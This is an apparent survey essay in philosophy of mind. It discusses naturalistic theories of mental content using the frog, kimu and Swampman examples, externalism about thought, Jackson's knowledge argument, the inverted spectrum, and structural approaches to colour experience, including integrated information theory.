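Fodor's rule gives the less expected result that the frog's S means "small dark moving thing", so the frog is right about the pellets. Flies and pellets both trigger S because they are small, dark and moving. The pellets' effect on S does not depend on the flies', since black pellets would still trigger S if every fly turned white and stopped triggering it. The rule could also seem to make S about a pattern of light on the retina, because small dark things trigger S only by casting that pattern into the eye.

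Millikan looks at what uses a signal as well as what causes it. She distinguishes the *producer* of a representation from its *consumer*, which responds to it. *Teleosemantics* illustrates the distinction with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. When one monkey gives the leopard call, the others run into trees, and when one gives the eagle call, they look up. Running into a tree helps a monkey survive if a leopard is nearby, so the leopard call means that a leopard is nearby. In Millikan's theory, a representation means whatever had to be true for the consumer to do its job in the way that helped its ancestors survive.

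The producer of S is the frog's visual system, and the consumer is the system that shoots out its tongue. The tongue system's job is to feed the frog, and it fed the frog's ancestors when S occurred in the presence of food. So S means "frog food here now", and the frog is right about the beetles but wrong about the pellets. S doesn't mean the light on the retina, because light does not feed a frog. S also doesn't have to be a reliable sign of food. Beavers splash their tails on the water to warn of danger, and other beavers dive. Even if nine splashes in ten were false alarms, a splash could still mean danger, provided that diving when the danger was real made the signal worth having.

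### Fly, food or small dark thing?

Critics of Millikan point out that a frog needs more than food to survive a meal, since an infected fly may kill it, and so may a crow standing nearby. They ask whether S then means "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that the frog's eye receives no information about infections or crows, so producing signals about them cannot be its job. But the frog's eye cannot detect whether something is nutritious either. She could say that small dark shapes are a good guide to food, but if infected flies are rare, the shapes are almost as good a guide to uninfected food.

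Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection alone cannot settle this dispute, because it does not favour one candidate meaning over another. In a pond where all the small dark moving things are flies, and all the flies are small, dark and moving, one frog might have a detector whose function is to find flies, while its neighbour has one whose function is to find small dark moving things. The two frogs would snap at the same things, eat equally well and leave the same number of offspring. Because the difference between the descriptions never affects their survival, we seem free to describe the function of either detector in either way.

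Karen Neander pointed out another source of uncertainty, which remains even in a pond with pellets. Selection usually favours a trait for a whole chain of effects. In her example, a new form of haemoglobin lets antelopes take up more oxygen, so they can live on higher ground with richer pasture, which makes them healthier, and they have more young. Likewise, selection favoured the frog's detector because it responded to small dark things, which helped the frog catch them and so fed it. The whole chain explains why frogs have the detector, but we can't tell from it which link S is about.

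Neander argues that the visual system has the function of *responding* to something, where responding to a thing means being caused by it to do something. Selection can favour only abilities that some ancestor had. No frog's eye has ever responded to a fly's nutritional value, or to its being a fly, so selection cannot have favoured that ability. Frogs' eyes did respond to small, dark, moving things, so that is what S represents. Neander adds a condition to exclude the light on the retina. Selection favoured responding to the light as a way of responding to the thing in the pond, not the other way round.

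Here is how the rules apply to the frog:

| Theory | What S represents | What S means in the frog | Is snapping at a pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Whatever causes it | Fly or beetle or pellet | No |
| Dretske in 1986 | What it has the function of indicating, if the animal can learn new signs of it | Nothing definite, if S is innate | No clear answer |
| Fodor | The cause on which its other causes depend | Small dark moving thing | No |
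| Millikan | What had to be the case for the tongue system to do its job | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | The cause to which selection favoured responding | Small dark moving thing | No |

On Neander's theory, a frog can still be wrong, though less often. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own legs. In these cases, S occurs in response to something large and misrepresents it as small.

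Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to argue that Millikan's theory gives some states implausible meanings. Kimus were once colour-blind, but a mutation gave some of them a brain state, B, that occurs when they see something red. These kimus enjoy B, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. Predators called snorfs hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. On Millikan's theory B means "no snorfs here", although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk up to a crowd of snorfs carrying a red flag. Pietroski thinks that B means "red", which is also what it means on Neander's later theory. Millikan accepts the consequence and argues that we shouldn't confuse what a state represents with what triggers it.

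Neander's theory seems the better account of what the kimu and the frog *see*. It also fits standard scientific theories of vision, which say that the brain represents an object's visible surface before any hidden properties that matter for survival. But Neander offers it only for perception. People can also think about tomorrow, even though tomorrow hasn't caused their thoughts, and Millikan's theory is better suited to contents like that.

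Other philosophers have proposed "small, dark, moving frog food" and "fly". According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the persistence of this problem has encouraged the idea that the project of explaining content naturalistically may be doomed. Karl Bergman thinks there may be no fact about which candidate is correct, and that this is as harmless as the vagueness of a word. That seems reasonable for frogs, provided the indeterminacy doesn't extend to people. When a woman thinks "that's a fly", her thought doesn't seem indefinite between flies and food.

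Philosophers also disagree about which states represent anything. Nicholas Shea requires, among other things, that a system can produce the same outcome in response to different inputs. A plant that closes its flowers in response to changes in either temperature or light just meets this condition, while one that responds only to temperature does not. Some critics think this counts too many systems as having representations. Accepting Shea's view does not require thinking that the plant is conscious.

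### Swampman

Dretske, Millikan and Neander all make content depend on the past. Davidson tested this kind of dependence in *Knowing One's Own Mind* with a story about himself. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy, and no one can tell it from Davidson.

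Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by the sounds he makes. Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. Davidson argued that words and thoughts get their content from a history of contact with things, and added that Swampman would begin to have thoughts once he had acquired such a history. If content depends on natural selection, Swampman also lacks the evolutionary history it requires. On the usual account, his eyes have no function without that history, and neither does anything in his brain.

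Most people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. Some defenders of function-based theories reply that this intuition is wrong. In 1700 it was natural to think that there could be water that was not H₂O, but water *is* H₂O, so there could not. In the same way, a theory of what content is may contradict what we find natural to say. The comparison helps only if we already have strong reasons to accept the theory, as we do for water. It is harder to rely on when supporters of function-based theories disagree about what a frog's mental state represents.

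Papineau replies that his theory is about the nature of content in the actual world, so it does not matter what an imaginary creature would think. Bence Nanay instead changes the theory of functions, so that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, regardless of the past. Swampman's eyes would help him avoid falling into the swamp, so on this account they have functions. Critics have attacked Nanay's theory of functions, but it does imply that Swampman has thoughts.

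The case is most difficult where it involves consciousness. Suppose that Swampman's first sight is a red flower. These three claims are each plausible, but they cannot all be true:

1. Swampman has the same experience that Davidson would have had, because their brains are exactly alike.
2. If Swampman has this experience, it seems to him that there is something red, and so he is in a state with representational content.
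3. None of Swampman's states has representational content, because he has no history.

Dretske gave up the first claim, so on his view two people with identical brains could differ in whether they feel anything. Neander and Papineau give up the second, so on their view Swampman can have an experience without representing anything. Someone who gives up the third has to find a source of content other than history, and experience itself is an obvious candidate.

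### The same brain, different thoughts

Swampman shows what follows if content depends on history. In 1975, Putnam used a story about a distant planet called Twin Earth to argue that the content of ordinary thoughts depends on something outside the head. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not water but something Davidson calls "twater". A woman on Earth and her twin on Twin Earth each look at a glass and say "Here's a glass of water." The first is talking about water and the second about twater, though neither could tell the two liquids apart. This suggests that they also believe different things.

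Since a human body contains a great deal of water, the women are not exact physical duplicates. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, avoids this difficulty by changing only how other people use a word. The argument has three steps:

1. A man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. He comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction.
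2. Imagine that the man had lived the same life, with the same body and the same physical history, up to the moment when he told the doctor of his fear. The only difference is that in his community doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to other ailments too, including the one in his thigh.
3. In this imagined community nobody has taught the man anything about arthritis, as we understand it, and his word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis. So he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He has a different belief, and his belief is true.

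Burge stipulates that the man's experience is the same in both communities, with "the same pains, visual fields, images, and internal verbal rehearsals". If Burge is right, the representational content of a thought can change while its phenomenal character stays the same. The content then does not supervene on the man's brain or even his whole body, though it might still supervene on his body and surroundings together.

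Davidson accepts the conclusion but doubts this argument for it. He used to believe that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis. Suppose he and a better-informed friend, Arthur, had both said that Carl had arthritis. Burge would say they held the same belief. But anyone reporting their opinions to a distant doctor should add what Davidson thought arthritis was, which suggests the two beliefs differed. Davidson prefers to argue from how people learn words. If only seeing the moon causes someone to accept a sentence, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon", and he thinks all thought depends on such connections. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, argues that Burge's example falls far short of showing what people on either side have taken it to show.

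Burge has since given other arguments, including one about perception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* traces several of them to the fact that people can think about a thing without knowing everything about its nature. A man may think about arthritis without knowing that it occurs only in joints, or about water without being able to tell it from a lookalike. What he is thinking about then depends partly on his surroundings. According to the encyclopedia, few philosophers now deny this.

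Even a perfect scan of the patient's brain would not reveal whether his thought was about arthritis or about the wider group of ailments. To find out, a scientist would have to learn how his neighbours use the word. Evidence from anaesthesia and unresponsive patients suggests, however, that whether he is conscious depends on the condition of his brain. It does not seem to depend on how his neighbours use words.

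### Is the thought an event in the brain?

Burge thinks his example also refutes token identity, the view that each particular mental event is some physical event. Gibbons (1993), in *Identity without Supervenience*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Let *b* be the event in the patient's brain that goes with his thought that he has arthritis in his thigh.
2. In the imagined community *b* would still have occurred, but the patient would not have had a thought about arthritis.
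3. No thought could have had a different content and still been the same thought.
4. So if *b* were the patient's thought, that thought could have occurred without its content, which the third step rules out.
5. So *b* is not the patient's thought.

Davidson answers with the example of sunburn. A sunburn is a condition of someone's skin, but it counts as a sunburn only because the sun caused it. If a lamp left another person's skin in exactly the same condition, that person would not be sunburned. The sunburn is still entirely in the skin, even though its cause is outside. In the same way, a thought can be an event in the brain even if it is about arthritis only because of something outside the brain. A review of Burge's essays, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, similarly argues against Putnam's remark that meanings "just ain't in the head", saying that they are in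 the head but that we classify them partly by what is outside it.

This shows that an event inside someone can have relational properties, but it does not yet answer Burge's argument. If *this very burn* could have come from a lamp, it could have existed without being a sunburn, and by the same reasoning *b* could have occurred without being about arthritis. The patient's thought, if it is *b*, could then have had a different content. Davidson cannot accept this, because he agrees with Burge's third step and calls its denial "absurd". He says that two people who are physically alike but think different things still have different causal histories, so the events in them are different events. This works for Swampman but is less convincing for the patient, because it is hard to see why a firing of certain nerve cells would have been a different firing if dictionaries had defined "arthritis"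 differently.

Gibbons denies the third step instead. The fact that we usually pick out a thought by its content doesn't show that it had to have that content. We pick out a table by its function, but its maker could have made the same wooden object as a sculpture. The object is a table because of what its maker intended, and nobody concludes that it is something more than the wood. Gibbons also points out that the conflict would remain even if Burge were wrong about arthritis. On almost any theory, a brain event has its content because of its relations to other things, and it could have occurred without those relations. Anyone who accepts token identity for thoughts must therefore accept that a thought could have had a different content, or none.

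Buchanan and Grzankowski, in *The Essence of the Mental*, think this gives up too much. If Oscar believes that Carla snores, it seems plain that this very belief could not have been about somebody else. One way to keep this intuition is to say that a brain event constitutes the belief without being identical to it, as a lump of clay constitutes a statue. The statue is essentially a statue, even though the clay could have existed without being one. Buchanan and Grzankowski object that a physicalist should still be able to say which physical thing the belief *is*. They propose that there are far more physical things than we usually recognise. Besides the brain state, which happens to be about Carla, there is another physical thing that is essentially about her, and Oscar's belief is that thing. This saves token identity only if we accept that all these additional things exist.

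Gibbons's answer seems to me simpler, and good enough for thoughts, but it is much less convincing for pain. Being about arthritis is plausibly a relation, like being someone's neighbour, and a thing can easily gain or lack a relation. Hurting does not seem to be a relation to anything outside the person, which is why Kripke found it absurd that a particular pain might have existed without being painful. So although Gibbons's answer defends token identity against Burge's argument, it does little to answer Kripke's.

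Burge's own conclusion is a "modest dualism". He thinks that identifying mental events with physical ones explains nothing and has no scientific support, though he doesn't believe in souls. He adds that thoughts have a rational structure, so that one can follow from another, whereas physical bonds hold material things together. This contrast is not decisive, because if relations to the outside world can make a brain event a thought about arthritis, relations among brain events might also make one thought a reason for another.

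### Starting from experience

Everyone discussed so far tries to explain content through causes, functions or surroundings, and leaves consciousness for later. Some hope to explain consciousness as a special kind of representation. Supporters of *phenomenal intentionality*, among them Terence Horgan, John Tienson and Angela Mendelovici, instead hold that the most basic kind of content comes from phenomenal character, and that other states have content only because of their connections with conscious ones. If they are right, nobody can reduce content to something physical without first reducing consciousness.

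Imagine a brain that has always lived in a vat, while a computer gives it the same experiences as a woman looking at a tomato. It would seem to the brain that something red and round was in front of it, and the brain would be wrong. Its experience would therefore have content, even though the brain had never encountered a tomato. Similarly, if Swampman has a reddish experience, it seems to him that something is red. These examples suggest that experience has some content whatever causes it. They won't persuade Neander or Papineau, who deny that experiences have to represent anything.

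In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) uses the example of colour to argue against theories like Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's. Tomatoes look red, but science might show that nothing has the property they appear to have. Our experiences of red would then always be wrong in the same way. But if an experience of red represents whatever surface property it regularly responds to, it represents a property that tomatoes do have, so it is usually right. The theories therefore seem to rule out in advance something that science might show to be true. Their defenders can reply that the property our experiences respond to is redness. But they would have to show this from the science of colour, since a theory of representation should not decide whether tomatoes are red.

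Starting from experience is also attractive because it might settle cases like the frog's. A woman who thinks "that's a fly" feels sure that she is not thinking "that's food", so perhaps consciousness gives her thought the definite content that natural selection could not. Davidson's discussion of the twins gives a reason for caution, because it shows that a person can be sure of what she is thinking even if something outside her experience determines what it is. If each twin is asked what she believes, she will correctly answer, in her own words, "that there's a glass of water". She is right because the same surroundings that fix the content of her belief also fix the meaning of her answer.

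Burge's patient is a more serious difficulty. His experience is the same in both communities but his beliefs differ, so phenomenal character cannot determine everything his thoughts are about. A supporter can say that it determines a more basic content, perhaps something like "the disease that people call 'arthritis'", and that the community determines the rest. But this concedes that causes and social practices help determine what thoughts are about. It is also unclear what sort of feeling could make a thought be about a disease, even in this basic way.

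The programme also raises a problem for laboratory research. Lettvin and colleagues could describe what a frog's nerve fibres detect without knowing whether frogs are conscious. But if only conscious states and states suitably connected with them are about anything, then S is not about flies, food or small dark things in a frog that feels nothing. The scientists' talk of signals explains a great deal about when frogs jump. A supporter could treat that talk as a convenient way of describing causes, but it seems arbitrary to accept the explanation while denying that S represents anything.

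Some neuroscientists take it for granted that mental states are about things. Kok (2026), in *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy*, says that conscious experience results when the brain retrieves memories, and defines intentionality as an "inherent property" of what memories contain. Calling it inherent leaves out the question that Dretske, Fodor, Millikan and Neander were trying to answer, which is how a mental state comes to be about something, such as a fly.

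Function-based theories and phenomenal intentionality may be right about different states. The frog's state S could be about small dark things because of what selection favoured, while the visual experience of a tomato could present something red because of how the experience feels. The content of the frog's state would then be easier to explain than why there is any experience at all, because a creature could have such a state and feel nothing. The content of the tomato experience would be at least as hard to explain as its phenomenal character.

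## Seeing red: can the character of an experience be explained?

Philosophers usually test theories of phenomenal character on colour. Vision scientists know a great deal about how the light from a tomato affects the eye and the visual cortex, and people can easily say which colours look alike. If nobody can explain the tomato's reddish look with these advantages, smells and moods are unlikely to be easier to explain.

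Nagel gave a general reason for doubt in 1974. Bats find their way by sonar, and scientists with quite different senses could learn all the physical facts about how sonar works. They would apparently still not know what using sonar is like for the bat, because knowing that seems to require a point of view like the bat's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how physicalism, the view that everything is physical, could be true. He did not conclude that it is false.

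### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson went further and argued that physicalism is false. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, describes a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Books and a black-and-white television have taught her every physical fact about the world, including what each brain state causes and what causes it. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. The argument is short:

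1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about other people.
2. She does not know every fact about them, because she learns something about them when she sees the tomato.
3. So some facts about other people are not physical.

The argument is about other people's experiences because Mary's own experience of red did not exist before she left, so there was nothing about it to know. A physicalist can agree that her brain has now changed. The threat to physicalism is that other people's experiences of tomatoes had a feature all along that she had missed. Jackson adds that better reasoning from what she knew would not have revealed it.

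Mary was conscious in her room and knew what it was like to see grey. When she saw the tomato, she learned only what one kind of experience is like, because she already knew that experience exists. Her example therefore separates phenomenal character from the existence of experience, which the zombie example does not do because a zombie lacks both.

Most people share Jackson's intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a survey in which 82 per cent of respondents said that Mary, in her room, would not know what it is like to see red. Daniel Dennett disagrees. He thinks that if someone tried to trick Mary with a blue banana, she would know from her complete knowledge of colour vision that it was the wrong colour. But even if she could recognise blue the first time she saw it, she might still be learning only then how blue looks.

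### An ability or a new concept

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains abilities without learning any facts. She can now recognise red things by their look, remember the experience and imagine it. On their view, she is like someone learning to ride a bicycle, who gains a skill but doesn't discover a truth missing from physics.

Jackson answered by supposing that Mary had once heard a lecture in her room about whether anyone can know what goes on in other minds. When she sees the tomato, she thinks she now knows more about other people's experiences. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from one case. Her abilities stay the same while she wavers, so she must be wondering about a fact. Jackson admitted this was not a proof.

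Earl Conee's example of Martha is also a problem for the reply. Martha is very good at visualising a shade that lies between two shades she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy and fire red. She can now imagine it, but until she does, she does not know what seeing it is like. Knowing what it is like therefore seems to require more than the ability to imagine it.

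More physicalists accept that Mary gains knowledge but say it is new knowledge of an old fact. Suppose John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten who he is and thinks he is in Venice. He may know that John is in Amsterdam and still be surprised to learn "I am in Amsterdam", though he has not learned a new fact about where anyone is. Similarly, Mary may already have known all about a certain brain state but now know about it in a new way, through a phenomenal concept that she could acquire only by having the experience.

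Martine Nida-Rümelin separates acquiring such a concept from using it. Her character Marianna moves from a black-and-white room to one with coloured chairs and abstract paintings, but nothing whose usual colour she could guess. She can now wonder whether the sky looks to other people the way a blue slide looks to her or the way a red one does. She finds out only when she goes outside. A physicalist can say that she then learns, in a new way, a physical fact about other people. As with pain, this would save physicalism without explaining why the brain state goes with a bluish look.

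Flanagan's reply has a similar drawback. He distinguishes the claim that everything is physical from the claim that the physical sciences have the language to express everything physical, and he thinks Mary's case may refute only the second. If he is right, the reddish look of the tomato can be a bodily event even though no textbook could convey it. A textbook could still describe how the capacity for consciousness evolved, so this is another reason to think that content is harder to explain than the capacity.

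### Why Jackson changed his mind

Jackson gave up his own argument in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. He had originally been an epiphenomenalist, a view on which the look of red played no part in making him write about it. Garvey (2011), in *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, reports that Jackson later called his defence of this view "a triumph of philosophical ingenuity over common sense".

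Jackson argues in *Postscript on Qualia* that we know afterwards what seeing red is like because seeing it leaves a trace in memory. The causes of this knowledge are purely physical, and people should not hold an opinion that goes beyond what the best account of what caused it requires. So, he concludes, Mary should not infer from what happened to her that experience has a nonphysical feature.

This gave Jackson a reason to reject the argument, but he still had to explain why Mary *seems* to learn something beyond the physical facts. He turned to representationalism, the view that how an experience represents the world determines how it feels. When a tomato looks red, the experience represents its surface as having some striking property. Information about complicated relations usually takes work to gather. For example, a visitor has to compare many records to find out whether today's weather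 is typical of Chicago. Mary gets such information at once when she sees red, just as people see at once that something is round, so she takes it for information about a simple new quality.

The main difficulty for representationalists is to say what an experience of red represents. Jackson told Garvey there were two options. The experience may represent a property that tomatoes have and that Mary already knew about under another name, in which case physicalists must say which property it is. Or tomatoes may have no such property, and colour is an illusion. Jackson said he alternated between the two views. When he favoured the first, he thought that a thing that looks red is represented as very like blood, very unlike the sky, closer to pink things than to black ones, and likely to catch the eye.

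Mary could have read that list in her room. If the list covered everything the experience represents, and representation settled how the experience feels, it is hard to see why she could not learn what seeing red is like by reading it. The philosopher Torin Alter argues in Closer to Truth's *Jackson's Representationalism and the Knowledge Argument* that even if phenomenal character is nothing more than representation, Mary still seems to learn what it is like to represent something in that way. Jackson's remark about quick information may explain why she overrates what she has learned, but it does not explain the reddish look.

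### The inverted spectrum

Levine presents another version of the difficulty with Norma, to whom the sky looks bluish, and Norman, to whom it looks yellowish. Norman would have learned to call the sky "blue" like everybody else, so it seems that no one could ever discover the difference. If their experiences represent the same property of the sky, representation does not settle how it looks to each of them. The idea that colors might look different to different people goes back to John Locke, who wondered in 1690 whether a violet might look to one man the way a marigold looks to another.

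Whether anyone could find out depends on how the colours resemble one another. Suppose that Norma and Norman look at pairs of coloured cards and rate how different the two cards look, from 0 for identical to 10. They experience red and green alike, but Norman's yellow and blue are the other way round. The table gives the ratings for two imaginary sets of colour experiences, one evenly spaced and one not:

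| Cards shown | Norma, even spacing | Norman, even spacing | Norma, uneven spacing | Norman, uneven spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Yellow and green | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Green and blue | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blue and red | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Red and green | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Yellow and blue | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With even spacing, the swap leaves every number unchanged. There are 24 ways to assign four looks to four cards, and eight of them, including the original, produce the same ratings. No comparison of ratings could show which of the eight a person had.

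With uneven spacing, red looks closer to yellow than to blue. Norman rates the red and yellow cards 6, because they look to him the way the red and blue cards look to Norma. Anyone who compares their two lists will notice the difference. Each of the other 23 assignments now changes at least one number. This requires both uneven pairs. If red and yellow were the only uneven pair, swapping red with yellow and green with blue at the same time would change no ratings.

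Human colour experience is uneven. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) describes how psychologists find this out. They ask people, for example, whether purple or orange looks more like a third colour, then place similar colours close together in an imaginary space. The colours form roughly a lopsided cone. In such a space, musical pitches form a spiral and tastes form a pyramid with four corners.

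### Locating red among its neighbours

These results suggest a way to explain phenomenal character. Perhaps the look of red is just red's position among the other colours. If so, a complete map of the similarities and differences between colours would explain it fully.

Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, develops a theory of this kind. He starts from *just noticeable differences*, the smallest differences between two stimuli that a person can detect. Researchers can measure these differences in hue, saturation and brightness to build a *quality space* of all the colours that a person can tell apart. To tell the colours apart, the person must have mental states that differ in corresponding ways. Rosenthal identifies the mental quality of red with the property that has red's place in this space.

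Rosenthal concludes that undetectable inversion is inconceivable because, he says, a creature with a symmetrical quality space could not tell the stimuli on one side from those on the other. That reason is mistaken. In the evenly spaced table, yellow and blue have mirror-image positions, but the creature rates them 8 apart and would never confuse them. Rosenthal's argument needs only his other claim, that no known sense has a symmetrical space, which rules out a swap like Norman's in people but not in every creature we can imagine.

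Rosenthal explains mental qualities and consciousness with separate theories. He thinks mental qualities can occur unconsciously and, as a higher-order theorist, that they become conscious when the person is aware of them. Diana Raffman found evidence that they can occur unconsciously. She showed people neighbouring patches of colour whose hues differed too little to notice. When she asked them to adjust a disk to match two patches they had just judged identical, their settings drifted with the wavelengths of the patches. Their visual systems were registering differences they did not consciously see.

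In an experiment by John Grimes, a large object in a picture changed from green to red while people moved their eyes, and 18 per cent of them missed the change. Rosenthal thinks that these people had the mental quality of red but were aware of themselves as seeing green. He says this awareness determines what the experience was like for them, while the mental quality affects how they react.

This answer weakens the explanation of phenomenal character. If awareness alone determines how an experience feels, then a mental quality's place in the space does not determine it. Rosenthal says that people are aware of a quality *as* having a certain place, which keeps the two theories connected. But the theory of qualities by itself would then explain only how people tell colours apart, consciously or not. Explaining how red looks would depend on the theory of awareness, which many philosophers reject.

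### Comparing 93 colours

Naotsugu Tsuchiya and others have a research programme that compares similarities to study what they call *qualia structure*. Its largest test of colour so far is reported in *Is my "red" your "red"?* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people viewed pairs from a set of 93 colours and rated how different the two colours looked.

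Researchers often compare such ratings by matching one person's red with another's red, and so on for every colour. This assumes that the same card produces corresponding experiences in both people, which is the point at issue. Kawakita and colleagues removed the labels. They represented each group's ratings as 93 points in space and had a computer align the two sets using only the distances between points within each set.

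In essence, if *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between colours *i* and *j* in one group, and *D*′ₖₗ the distance between colours *k* and *l* in the other, the computer looks for the matching Γ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Γᵢₖ is roughly the probability that colour *i* in the first group corresponds to colour *k* in the second. In a good matching, colours that are far apart in one group correspond to colours that are equally far apart in the other. The researchers looked at the labels only after they had done the matching.

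The researchers drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical vision and repeated this 20 times with new random groups. On average, the computer's first choice was right for 51 per cent of the colours. The right colour was among its first three choices for 83 per cent, and among its first five for 94 per cent. Guessing would have produced about 1, 3 and 5 per cent. The computer could not match the colour-blind participants' cloud with that of people with typical vision.

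A mismatch between the structures of two people's colours is more informative than a match. The researchers infer from a mismatch that the two people's experiences differ. If the structures match, the experiences may be the same, but Kawakita and colleagues say that a match is only a necessary condition for this. Ratings can reflect not only how the colours look but also what people know about them, for instance that red and orange both count as "warm".

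The study cannot show whether anyone is like Norman. Each participant rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, far too few to map one person's colours, so the researchers had to combine the answers of everyone in a group. If one person in a hundred saw colours swapped, the combined ratings would hardly change. The University of Tokyo says the team still has to compare individuals.

### A structure of causes and effects

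Supporters of integrated information theory also think that character is structure, but they do not start by comparing experiences. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, argue that each experience has a structure of its own, whatever other experiences the person might have had. They claim that the experience is identical with a structure of causes and effects, which they find roughly as follows:

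1. Introspection picks out what every experience has in common. It exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unified, definite and structured.
2. Theorists restate these properties as requirements on a physical system, in terms of how the system affects itself.
3. They look for the set of units, such as nerve cells, whose power to affect itself is least reducible to the separate powers of its parts. They call this set the *complex*.
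4. For each group of units in the complex, they work out which units it has its cause in and which it has its effect on. They also record how these causes and effects overlap.

The causes, effects and overlaps together form the *Φ-structure* (Φ is pronounced "phi"). In the theory, this structure accounts for both the *quantity* and the *quality* of consciousness. The quantity is a single number, Φ, that measures how much information the complex integrates, and the quality is the arrangement of the Φ-structure. Two structures could have the same Φ but different arrangements, so you couldn't tell from even a perfect measurement of Φ whether someone was seeing a tomato or hearing a trumpet.

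Most of the evidence for the theory is about quantity. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has about four times as many nerve cells as the cortex and thalamus, but people can lose much of it and stay conscious. Grasso and colleagues explain that its small circuits work largely independently and so cannot form a large complex. PCI, which measures the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, is also evidence about quantity at most. Someone could accept all this evidence and still reject the theory's account of how experiences feel.

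The most developed part of that account is about why space feels extended. When a person looks at a page, every region of it, large or small, seems to be somewhere in relation to the others. Grasso and colleagues call these regions *spots*. If each nerve cell in a row from A to G exchanges signals with its neighbours, the group CDE has both its cause and its effect in those same three cells. The researchers think this is why a spot seems to stay where it is.

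Spots also have to fit together. The group CDE includes CD and is part of BCDEF, so its spot contains a smaller spot and lies within a larger one. CDE and DEF share the cells D and E, which gives their spots a definite distance from each other. CDEF contains both groups and nothing more, so their spots join without a gap. A grid of cells in the visual cortex would do this in two dimensions.

The feeling that time flows has a different explanation. If the signals run only one way along the row, CDE has its cause in D and E but its effect in C and D, so the two no longer coincide. This is supposed to explain why each moment seems to slip away into the one before it.

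This account is far more detailed than the claim that a certain brain area is responsible for the experience of space, and it makes predictions. For example, if an injury destroys part of the visual cortex, the space around the blind region should look warped, as if someone had sewn its edges together. Researchers are now testing this. Grasso and colleagues also predict that a change in the structure should alter an experience even when activity and behaviour stay comparable. This is harder to test because researchers learn about an experience from what people say or do, so nobody could tell that it had changed if behaviour stayed the same in every respect.

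Colour is much further from being explained. People can find regions within regions on a page, but they cannot find parts in the redness of red. Grasso and colleagues conjecture that each colour corresponds to a small structure produced by a tightly connected group of cells, and they call this a proof of concept. They reason that if structure accounts for space, time and objects, it should account for red as well. This inference is risky. They began with space, time and objects because introspection reveals some of their structure, and red may be different.

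### The same structure with different qualities

Bertrand Russell held that physics reveals the structure of the world but not the qualities of the things that have that structure. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for this view by pointing out that any collection of things can have any structure, as long as there are enough of them.

The same is true of colour. We can number any 93 brain states in any order and define the "distance" between two of them as the difference that people reported between the two colours with those numbers. The brain states then have exactly the structure of colour experience, as would 93 pebbles numbered in the same way. If a theory claims only that *some* relation among brain states has the same structure as colour experience, we learn almost nothing from it except that there are at least 93 brain states.

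Structuralists can reply by specifying a particular relation in advance, such as how far apart cells lie in a map on the cortex, or how strongly they affect one another. If that relation then matches the colour ratings, the match is a real discovery, because it might have failed. The ratings also measure something specific, which is how alike two colours look. Integrated information theory avoids Newman's problem in this way, by specifying which causes and effects matter. Kleiner similarly warns researchers to be careful about which structure they attribute to consciousness and what they assume when they match structures.

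This answers Newman but leaves a related worry. Suppose Norma has a twin to whom every colour looks some way that Norma has never experienced. The differences among the twin's colours are the same size as Norma's, including those between the uneven pairs. The twin has not swapped yellow and blue, so we cannot detect the difference from ratings, as we could with Norman. If such a twin is possible, there is more to the look of red than its relations to other colours.

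Researchers on qualia structure sometimes appeal to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem from category theory. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* that, according to the lemma, the complete set of an object's relations to other objects fully characterises it. But the theorem treats two objects with the same pattern of relations as equivalent. It applies to experiences only if an experience is nothing more than such a pattern, and the example of the twin calls this into question.

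Rosenthal would reply that nobody can say how the twin's experiences differ from Norma's. People describe a colour by comparing it with others, as when they say that orange is between red and yellow or that pink is a pale red. He thinks those who believe Mary learns something are equally evasive about what it is. This is a fair challenge, but people may be unable to put a difference into words because colour words work by comparison, even if there is more to the colours themselves than their relations to one another.

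Hendren and colleagues think their theory is better placed because it begins with experience. When philosophers start from physics and declare that a brain process is an experience, the identity seems "brute", a fact without a reason. Integrated information theorists instead look for a causal structure to match what they have already found in experience, which makes their choice of structure less arbitrary. But it does not explain why overlapping causes and effects should feel like overlapping regions of a page, since a club's committees can overlap without anyone feeling extended in space.

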